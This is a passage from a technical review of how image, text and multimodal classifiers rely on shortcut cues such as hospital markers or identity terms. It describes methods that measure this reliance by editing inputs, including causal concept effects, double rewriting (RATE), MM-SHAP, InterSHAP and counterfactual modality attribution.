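Whether the text or the image was replaced with an opposite one, GPT-5's answers agreed with the text 82% of the time and with the image 18% of the time. Its accuracy without an image was also almost 82%. GPT-5 could get some information from the X-rays, since it reached 0.67 from images alone, but that information hardly affected its answers once there was text. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, had found a similar dependence on text in six open models, for eye scans as well as X-rays.

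Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the text contained, which Restrepo and colleagues describe in one place as the patient's history and in another as a report of the radiological findings. If it contained a radiologist's findings, relying on it would be reasonable, especially as the labels in this dataset come from such reports. A second experiment gives clearer evidence that models rely on text when they shouldn't. The researchers added up to five invented earlier reports, such as a brain scan and a knee X-ray, with normal results if the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal results if it was normal. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. But one of the five reports was for an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor might reasonably consider.

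Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided the problem of informative reports. Most of their 2,548 yes-or-no questions named a finding and asked whether it was present. A medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions, but the finding was present in all of them, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

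They then kept each question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything and so never changed a correct answer. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but also 14% when it had the same label. The other three multimodal models used the images. They changed 22 to 26% of their correct answers when the label was the same and 48 to 54% when it was the opposite, so about half of their correct answers stayed the same even when the evidence was reversed. On the questions that require the image, the best of them, Gemma 4, beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a set of 200 X-rays where the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

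### Cues in the image

Images are sometimes a stronger source than text. On the misogynous memes, Kumari and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 64.5% for an image-only classifier built on an object detector and 54.2% for a text-only BERT. They mention that the mere presence of a woman in the picture can trigger a wrong label.

Medical images often contain arrows, circles and other marks added to point out the finding. An arrow may be part of the question, but it becomes a shortcut if the model is supposed to find the abnormality itself. Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points for one version of Qwen3.5 and by 3.6 for GPT-5.4 mini. Other models' explanations often mentioned the marks, but removing the marks reduced those models' accuracy only a little. An explanation that mentions a cue is therefore poor evidence that the model's answer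 depends on that cue.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the opposite case by blacking out the relevant evidence, the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17 to 34% of the correct answers of the three multimodal models that used the image. It changed only 6% for an image-only classifier, though that classifier was the most accurate system at judging whether findings were present. The classifier may have learned cues elsewhere in the film, but the result doesn't prove a shortcut, because a finding can also be visible outside the marked region. An enlarged heart, for instance, changes the outline of the whole chest.

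In everyday photographs, the usual shortcuts are backgrounds and objects that tend to appear together. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected cases from existing question-answering benchmarks. In one, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the umbrella can lead a model to answer that it is raining. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading cue could explain. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue.

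| Model | Original misleading images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of the cues, because the original images are ones GPT-4o had already failed on and the generated ones passed a filter for large drops. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks, not the same scenes without the cue, so they may also be easier. The table still shows that a cue found through GPT-4o's mistakes tends to mislead models from other companies, but not how often this happens in normal use. The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of the errors the search began with, though such a strict search will have missed some.

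### Pairings of words and pictures

Some cues predict the answer only when the classifier combines image and text. A snowy slope makes "yes" a likely answer to "Are there skis in this image?" but not to "Is there a toaster in this image?", and the question about skis doesn't predict the answer without the slope. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that such associations often come from standard photograph collections in which objects mostly appear in their typical surroundings.

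*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by replacing one object in a photograph with another that rarely appears beside the remaining objects, then asking models about an object that was left unchanged. In the paper's example, a model may miss a pair of skis when a bear stands on them instead of a person. Across nine models, accuracy on the unchanged objects fell by between 1.8 and 8.1 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 81.9% to 73.8%.

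They also asked about objects that weren't in the picture but often accompany the one they had removed. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 10.2 points after the edit because the models wrongly said "yes" less often. Both results fit a reliance on familiar combinations, but they also fit a general tendency to say "no" more often about edited images, which may look slightly unnatural. Replacing the object with another common companion would separate the two explanations, because the image would still look edited but would contain a familiar combination. The drops are much smaller than the gaps in the umbrella study, where the researchers had selected for failures.

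Memes also contain such pairings. Kumari and colleagues describe a harmless meme that the classifier mislabeled, apparently because the meme combined the word "marriage" with a picture of a woman. Benign confounders don't necessarily block such a shortcut, because replacing either the word or the picture in a harmful meme breaks the pairing and also makes the meme harmless.

### How a second modality corrects or hides a shortcut

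A second modality can correct a shortcut by supplying evidence against it. Suppose a meme classifier adds a text score to an image score. The text "love the way you smell today" contributes 2 towards "hateful", and a picture of roses contributes −3. The total is −1, so the classifier correctly labels the meme harmless. In the misogyny experiments, the text-only BERT had a total false-positive difference of 32.6 across identity terms, and adding an image encoder reduced it to 12.4. But LXMERT, another model that uses both modalities, still had a total of 27.2.

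This correction works only if the classifier has learned from the images, which a good text cue can prevent. With cross-entropy loss, each example changes the score with a strength of 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Before training, the probability and the strength are both about 0.5. Once the text contributes a score of 2 for the correct label, the probability is 0.88 and the strength drops to 0.12. The image part then learns about a quarter as fast from that example, even if the picture contains the evidence needed for the task. With a benign image confounder, the same text gives the correct label a probability of only 0.12, so the strength is 0.88 and the image part has to account for the difference. If a dataset has few such examples, the classifier can end up depending mostly on one modality even though it receives both.

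The second modality can also hide a shortcut from a researcher who is looking for it. Take the X-ray classifier that relied partly on a hospital marker, and suppose that the same hospital uses a standard phrase in its reports. Let the probability of "abnormal" be

0.6 × F + 0.4 × max(M, P),

where F (the findings) and M (the marker) are as before, and P is 1 if the phrase is in the report and 0 otherwise. On a film with both cues, erasing the marker changes nothing because the phrase remains. Deleting the phrase changes nothing because the marker remains. Only removing both lowers the probability, by 0.4. Someone who edited the image alone would measure no reliance on the marker, even though the classifier is using the patient's hospital to make its prediction.

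## How is the effect of a concept measured by editing the input?

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed the causal concept effect as a way to explain a classifier's decisions. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), it is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E stands for the average over images. Most of the error in the estimates comes from producing the edited inputs. Almost all the experiments below use classifiers of images alone or of text alone.

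### What the definition assumes

Goyal and colleagues model the origin of an image in two steps:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, further noise)

The function h determines which concepts an image has, and g turns them into pixels. Correlations between concepts come from h, which in the X-ray example often produces the marker and the illness together. An intervention on C₀ runs h as usual, overwrites only the value of C₀, and passes the result to g.

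This assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. The assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as night and daylight in a street scene. The model also leaves out any influence of one concept on another. For example, changing the years of experience on a CV but not the job titles may produce a CV that no real applicant would send.

The effect also depends on g. We can set "car" to present by pasting the same picture of a car into every street scene or by photographing streets with real cars. A classifier may respond differently to the two, so a measured effect is specific to how the change was made.

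An average can also hide effects on single inputs. Suppose a marker raises the probability of "abnormal" by 0.4 on half of the films and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half. The causal concept effect is then zero, although the marker changes the output for every film. The individual effect is the same difference for one input, f(x with the concept) − f(x without it). In this example, the average absolute size of the individual effects is 0.4. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) bases its evaluation on individual effects in order to identify what caused a model's output for an actual input.

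### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first tried their measure on images that they could edit perfectly. Each image contained one bar, and the task was to classify it as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers then changed the colour of each test bar without altering its position or width. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction for both colours, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero.

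They compared this result with TCAV, a widely used score for concepts. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a network's representations of images with the concept from those of images without it, which gives a direction for the concept in the representation space. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for the class.

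TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible, even though the network ignored colour. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation inflated the score. If most red bars are horizontal, a direction that separates red from green will also partly separate horizontal from vertical, and the network does respond to orientation. The score also counts images regardless of how strongly the network responds, so a tiny sensitivity can produce a 1.0. When the colours were balanced across the classes, TCAV correctly gave zero.

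The network did learn the shortcut when exceptions were rarer. The effect was 0.47 with 98% agreement between colour and class, and 0.58 with 99%.

### Generating the edited image

There is usually no direct way to change only the concept in a photograph. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers with a decoder network that rebuilds an image from such a list. Both networks also receive the class and the concept as inputs. After training, one can change the concept, keep the decoder's other inputs fixed, and generate the edited image.

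They used this generator in two ways. For the decoder-only estimate, they drew a random list of numbers, generated one image from it with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's outputs. For the encoder-decoder estimate, they compressed a real photograph, flipped the concept, generated an edited version, and compared the classifier's outputs on the original and edited photographs. The second method can be used to study chosen images, such as those that the classifier gets wrong.

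To check the estimates, Goyal and colleagues needed data with known effects. Besides using the bars, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same place and size. They chose these two easily confused classes because the classifiers ignored the object when the classes were more distinct. The percentages below show how often the concept (red, or the object) appeared in each class.

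| Images | Concept in each class | Known effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | No intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
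| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The "No intervention" column gives the difference in average output between images that happen to have the concept and images that don't, and it was too high every time. The decoder-only estimate was never off by more than about 0.06, while the encoder-decoder estimate was off by up to 0.35. This is probably because the decoder-only estimate compares two generated images, whereas the encoder-decoder estimate compares a photograph with a generated image, so any detail the generator loses counts as part of the concept's effect.

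On handwritten digits in 13 colours, the decoder-only and encoder-decoder estimates both came within 0.005 of known effects between 0.058 and 0.094. For photographs of celebrities, the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues used a different image generator as the reference. This is a weaker check, because two generators may make similar mistakes. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blonde hair, the reference effect on a gender classifier was 0.52, compared with a decoder-only estimate of 0.59 and an encoder-decoder estimate of 0.51.

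A generator trained on biased data can learn the bias. If bicycles and cars usually appear together, it may also draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests for exposing a bad generator. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On the coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, against a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. A generator that passes both tests may still handle the concept of interest incorrectly.

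### Why real edits are imperfect

Another approach is to change only the part of the photograph that shows the concept. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used one model to find every patch of a concept such as grass in a set of photographs and another to give those patches a different texture, such as snow. They then measured how much accuracy an image classifier lost. Changing the grass cut accuracy on croquet balls by 25% and had no effect on collies. Accuracy on damselflies fell 15% more when the plants were given a floral texture than when they were given a snowy one, so the effect of plants is a single number only if the replacement is specified.

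Hiding the region avoids the choice of a new texture, but the region still has to be filled with something. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair et al., 2026) describes seven ways of filling it. Blurring leaves much of the original colour, so part of the concept survives. Solid black removes the concept completely, but the classifier may react to the flat black patch, which ordinary photographs don't contain. For each image, the method picks the filling that best removes the concept according to a separate image-text model. In nine of the ten image-captioning models tested, hiding a tie made male words less likely relative to female ones. The method can't measure the effect of concepts that have no location in the image, such as lighting.

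A language model can rewrite text fluently, but it often changes more than the intended concept. For example, it may correct spelling or tidy the formatting while changing the tone. If the classifier responds to these extra changes, that response becomes part of the measured effect. Even a perfect edit measures only what the concept adds to the cues that remain in the input.

### Rewriting twice

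Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by making the edit twice. They built the method for reward models, which score the quality of a text and help to train language models. It works as follows:

1. Take a text and note whether it has the concept.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the text so that the concept is reversed and nothing else changes.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the concept is back to its original value.
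4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score without the concept from the score with it. Leave out the original text.
5. Average these differences over many texts.

An example from the paper shows why this helps. The concept is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. In the reviews that start with a vowel, the researchers had added typing errors to 30% of the words. The rewriting model, GPT-4o, corrected these errors without being asked.

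| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of correcting it cancels out.

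Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, so the model must be equally likely to fix typing errors whether it is adding the concept or removing it. The side effects must also be additive in the output. If W is the concept and S stands for everything that a rewrite may change by accident, the score has to be a sum a(W) + b(S). (The function a may also depend on features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic.) The average difference between the rewrites is then

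[a(1) + average of b(S)] − [a(0) + average of b(S)] = a(1) − a(0).

The average of b(S) is the same in both brackets because of the first assumption. The original text has its own value of S, so its b(S) would not cancel.

Both assumptions can fail. If a language model adds detail when it makes an answer more helpful and cuts detail when it makes one less helpful, the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite and remains in the result. Additivity is doubtful for a classifier that outputs probabilities, because raising the score for a class by 2 moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but the same increase moves 0.88 only to 0.98. The scores before the softmax function are safer to use. The concept must also make sense for the text being rewritten. After two changes of sentiment, one neutral question about folding clothes to the same size became a question about folding them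 to "annoyingly the same size".

In the full experiment with film reviews, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words. As it rose, both a plain comparison of the original reviews and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel. The double rewrite's estimates stayed close to zero. They then measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while making positive reviews longer and negative ones shorter in the data. The plain comparison's estimates again changed with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single rewrite's drifted downwards. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, whose true size was unknown but should have stayed constant as the researchers changed the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. Both rewriting methods gave fairly steady estimates, and the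 double rewrite's were steadier.

The correction also changed conclusions about reward models in actual use. Plain comparisons greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness relative to the double rewrite, and understated the effect of sentiment. Much of reward models' well-known preference for long answers may therefore come from how people measured it. One model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than the plain comparison suggested. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

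Reber and colleagues tested their method only on text. The same reasoning would apply to an image editor that removes a marker and then puts it back, if the side effects of the two edits match. But this would measure the marker's effect on edited images, which could differ from its effect on the originals if the additivity assumption fails.

### Checking against edits that people wrote

A measured effect can look plausible and still be wrong, so researchers compare estimates with effects they trust more. Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time making one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other workers checked each edit, and five rated each text from one to five stars. In the paper's toy example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but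 complains about the waiter. Editing the review to call the lobster terrible lowers its rating to two stars.

The reference effect is the change in a sentiment classifier's output between a review and its edited version. Abraham and colleagues tested how closely various explanation methods, including TCAV, could predict this change without access to the edited version. Most did no better than a simple baseline called matching, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's output on that review with its output on the original.

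These reference effects depend on what crowdworkers thought an edited review should look like. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) replaces the crowdworkers with an explicit causal model. The model first draws values for concepts such as a nurse's age, gender and department, with some concepts influencing others. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a random personal background and a template. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same background and template. GPT-4o always picks the most likely next word, so the two texts don't differ because of random word choice. The researchers built three datasets this way: interviews about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants.

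Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. The best was a form of matching that judges similarity with a text encoder trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time. Edits by a language model, which had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews, had an average error of 0.55 and ordered pairs correctly only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit short texts much as people do.

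This result is weaker evidence against editing than it seems. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing gender can change them too. The reference effect includes these consequences, whereas reliance is the effect of changing one concept while holding everything else fixed. An edit that changes only gender could therefore measure reliance correctly and still score badly. Matching also had an advantage because it drew its candidates from texts produced by the same causal model.

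The causal model also gives each concept's true effect on the outcome, which can be compared with the concept's effect on a classifier's predictions. For gender and workplace violence, the true effect was 1.27 (the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all classes). The effect was 1.31 for a small language model trained on the data and 0.59 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on the data. Toker and colleagues think developers have trained models like GPT-4o to respond less to demographic concepts. However, for race in the same dataset, the effect on GPT-4o's predictions was 0.72, compared with a true effect of 0.48.

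### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also create a shortcut on purpose to test whether a method detects it. Tokas and colleagues put a coloured block at a fixed position in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They varied the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained a separate classifier at each level. As blocks became more common, the classifiers did worse on images without them.

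For each classifier, they hid real concepts such as glasses or blond hair and averaged the sizes of the resulting changes in its output. A classifier that relies on the block should respond less to the real concepts. The average did fall as the classifiers came to depend on the block, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV scores were not significantly correlated with dependence on the block (0.27 and −0.42).

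Tokas and colleagues never measured the effect of hiding the block itself, so the experiment tests whether their method detects declining use of real concepts, not whether it would find the shortcut. Their paper is also inconsistent about what they correlated the averages with. They describe it in one passage as accuracy on images without blocks, and in another as the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on images with blocks. Both fall as blocks become more common, so a positive correlation means the same thing in either case.

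They planted the shortcut because their main comparison hid parts of the image to compute both their scores and the reference effects. The two may therefore agree partly because the classifier reacts to the hidden patch in both. In that comparison, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference effects was between 0.42 and 0.62 on faces and between 0.26 and 0.34 on everyday scenes, higher than for TCAV in every case.

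### Testing shortcuts found in real data

The true effect of a shortcut that arose by itself is unknown, so Ravuru and Srivastava use paired statistical tests. A language model proposed 625 patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, with a short program to detect each one. The researchers kept ten after removing duplicates and weak correlations. GPT-4o then edited the pattern out of each example, the program confirmed that it was gone, and another language model checked that the correct answer had not changed. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by at least a set amount and the drop is statistically significant.

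Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns. "Entailment" means the first sentence implies the second.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (percentage points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Passed | Passed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Passed | Passed |
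| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Passed | Failed |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Failed | Failed |

The last pattern is the one with a high odds ratio that neither model seemed to use. The evidence that neither used it is weak because only 27 edited pairs were available. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still consider the pattern unused, but its average change for BERT was larger than that of the pattern above it, which passed the test. It would be safer to call this case undecided.

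Some of the confirmed effects are probably too large. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the researchers removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit for each one. On toxic comments, all ten patterns passed the test when removed together, but when the researchers removed only exclamations, such as interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer significant. The test also compares each original with a single rewrite, so it doesn't separate the effect of removing the pattern from the effects of other changes GPT-4o made. The researchers could have measured those other effects with a second rewrite that restored the pattern.

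Ravuru and Srivastava also tested sentiment words in film reviews, such as "terrible" and "superb". These words correlate strongly with the label, but none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. This is partly because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a replacement for "terrible" still had to be negative. The classifier didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied strongly on negative language in general. In a check of 100 accepted edits from the main experiment, 94 had kept the right label.

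A significant effect doesn't show that a pattern is spurious either. The largest change on toxic comments, 66.8 percentage points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are arguably core features, since they often make a comment toxic. The edits measure how much the classifier relies on such words, but people still have to judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

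## How can one tell whether the image or the text carries the shortcut?

The edits described so far test a concept that someone already suspects is a shortcut. When nobody suspects a particular concept, first finding out whether a prediction depends mainly on the image or on the text narrows the search.

Asking the model which input it relied on doesn't work well. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models a film's poster and plot summary and asked for its genres, along with the genres that each input alone would have supported. Based on the models' answers, the text alone would have been enough, and the poster alone would not, for 48.8% of films. When the researchers removed each input in turn, this held for 25.5%. The models' answers also implied that 14.3% of films needed both inputs, but the removal tests showed that 38% did.

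One can also compare accuracy with and without the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out that this can miss reliance on the image. If the image misleads a model into a wrong answer and the model is also wrong without it, accuracy doesn't change. The same can happen with right answers when a model judges whether a caption matches a picture. A model that rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject it when there is no photograph. Changes in the model's output are therefore a better measure of reliance than changes in its accuracy.

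### Adding up words and image patches

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP score uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the words and image patches, and the payoff is the model's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output when the word is added to a random selection of the other words and patches, with everything else masked. To get the text's share, MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values of all the words and divides by the total for words and patches together. On a set of caption-matching tests, this share averaged 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Models can therefore differ in whether they rely more on the image or the text for the same task.

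Pollard and Wray (2025) explain in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* that taking absolute values can exaggerate the contribution of a modality with many parts, because many small values add up to a large total. Suppose one image patch has a value of 1, ten words each have a value of 0.1, and another ten each have a value of −0.1. The words' values sum to zero, but the text's share is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. Parcalabescu and Frank tried to limit this problem by using about as many patches as words.

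In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) also criticise MM-SHAP for discarding the interaction between modalities. This omission is serious for memes, because a harmless picture and harmless words can be hateful together.

### Splitting the score into three terms

To measure an interaction, one needs four versions of the input, because each modality can be either original or replaced. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, build their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), on these four combinations. They score each one by the log-odds of the class that the classifier originally predicted, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Here is an invented example for an X-ray and its report:

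| Image | Text | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Edited | −2 | 0.12 |
| Original | Edited | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Edited | Original | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Original | Original | 3 | 0.95 |

The three terms are:

- image: 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5
- text: −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5
- interaction: 3 − 1.5 − (−1.5) + (−2) = 1.0

They sum to 5, the full difference between the original input (3) and the fully edited one (−2). Their shares of that total are 70%, 10% and 20%.

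The interaction is the effect of restoring both originals beyond the sum of their separate effects. Restoring the text adds 0.5 when the image is edited but 1.5 when the image is original, so the interaction is 1.0. Ordinary Shapley values would hide it by splitting it equally between the modalities, for totals of 4.0 for the image and 1.0 for the text. The shares also depend on the scale. With probabilities instead of log-odds, the interaction's share in this example would be 9%. An interaction can also be negative, which *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) interprets as redundancy between the modalities. This could happen if either the film or the report were enough to identify the hospital.

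In an earlier version of this idea, *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis* (Miyanishi and Nguyen, 2023) described detecting hateful memes as estimating a treatment effect, where the treatment is the combination of image and text. Miyanishi and Nguyen took a classifier's output for a hateful meme and subtracted its outputs for two harmless variants, one with a different image and one with a different text. They did this for 162 hateful memes, using the dataset's benign confounders where these existed and random replacements elsewhere. Their formula leaves out the fourth combination, in which both image and text are replaced. As a result, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 would get an effect of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, even though its output never changes. Adding the fourth output gives the correct effect of zero.

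*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, which uses all four combinations of original and replaced modalities. It takes replacements from other training examples and averages the results. Wenderoth and colleagues first tested it on artificial data in which the label depended on whether two hidden bits, one in each modality, differed. Neither modality was informative alone, and InterSHAP attributed 98.0% of a trained network's behaviour to the interaction. When one modality held all the information, the figure was 0.2%. When both held the same information, it was 38.6% for a network that joined the modalities at the start and 1.1% for one that joined them near the end. A large interaction therefore doesn't prove that the task requires both modalities.

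Swapping in another patient's whole report can show that the text matters, but not which sentence. CMA instead looks for small edits that change the prediction, so that a person can inspect them.

### Generating the edits

CMA gets its edits from two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to restore damaged data. The image model removes noise. If one adds some noise to an X-ray and lets the model remove it, the result is a slightly different but plausible X-ray. The change can be confined to a small window. The text model treats a report as a row of sentences, some of which it blanks out and refills with sentences from the training reports. The search needs only the classifier's probabilities:

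1. Propose new sentences, favouring those that the text model rates as plausible and that lower the probability of the original class.
2. Pair each new text with a noisy copy of the image and begin removing the noise.
3. At intervals, estimate what the finished image will look like and run the classifier on it with the new text. Give each candidate a weight of (1 − p)^λ, where p is the probability of the original class and λ sets the strength of the steering. With λ = 1, a candidate with p = 0.5 gets five times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Duplicate candidates with high weights and drop those with low ones.
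4. Accept a finished pair if the predicted class has changed and stays changed when further rounds of adding and removing noise alter the image slightly.
5. Keep a few accepted pairs, favouring different texts and small changes, and average the log-odds over them.

If no pair passes, CMA uses the candidate with the lowest log-odds and marks the search as unsuccessful. In the main experiments, the edits changed the prediction for every synthetic digit and for 98.5% of chest X-rays.

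The three terms depend on which edits the search finds. An accepted pair may change only one modality. If it changes only the image, the text term and the interaction for that pair are exactly zero, even if a different text edit would also have changed the prediction. The search also steers the text more directly than the image, because the classifier influences how texts are both proposed and selected, but only how images are selected. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect which edits the search finds.

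### Tests with known answers

Hasić and colleagues first built two classifiers that each relied on a known modality. Each input paired a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier had to identify the digit, and the other had to identify the number in the text. Neither was taking a shortcut, since each task required only one modality. Over 100 inputs per classifier, CMA assigned an average share of 87.7% to the image for the digit classifier and 88.5% to the text for the number classifier.

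They then planted three shortcuts. In the digit images, a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs. In the text records, a line naming a site revealed the label in another 2%. The third shortcut was a hospital marker that indicated "abnormal" in 6% of 2,182 chest X-rays with reports from the OpenI collection. When other evidence contradicted the shortcut, the classifiers still followed the corner marker 83% of the time, the site line 77% and the hospital marker 97%. The tests used only cases in which the classifier had followed the shortcut.

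To detect such cases, CMA compares a prediction's three terms with those of a reference population of 200 digit inputs or 100 X-rays. It puts the terms on a common scale and measures the distance to the 25th most similar reference case. A large distance means the prediction is unusual. The results below use the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random case without one. Overlap is the area that the edit (or the highlighted region) shares with the planted marker, divided by the total area the two cover together.

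| | CMA | InterSHAP | MM-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the image for the image classifier | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Picks the text for the text classifier | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Detection, digits | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.438 |
| Detection, X-rays | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.360 |
| Overlap with image marker, digits | 0.97 | – | 0.16 |
| Overlap with image marker, X-rays | 0.84 | – | 0.08 |

MM-SHAP gave the text an average share of 55% for the classifier that needed only the image. This may be because MM-SHAP tends to add up many small values, but Hasić and colleagues did not test this.

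InterSHAP detected shortcuts about as well as CMA, so CMA's advantage is in locating them. The best overlap from any other method was 0.56 for digits and 0.15 for X-rays. Erasing the corner marker changed one prediction from 0 to 7, the digit actually shown, and erasing the hospital marker changed an X-ray's prediction from "abnormal" to "normal". Changing only the text had no effect on either prediction. These shortcuts were probably easier to locate than most real ones, because the rest of the evidence contradicted the marker and erasing it was enough to change the prediction. If an X-ray has both a marker and clear signs of illness, the search may have to edit the signs of illness as well.

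The detection results come from very few cases, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each X-ray group. When CMA flagged predictions in the most unusual 10% by rank, it caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts without a false alarm. But with no false alarms among only ten X-rays, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit.

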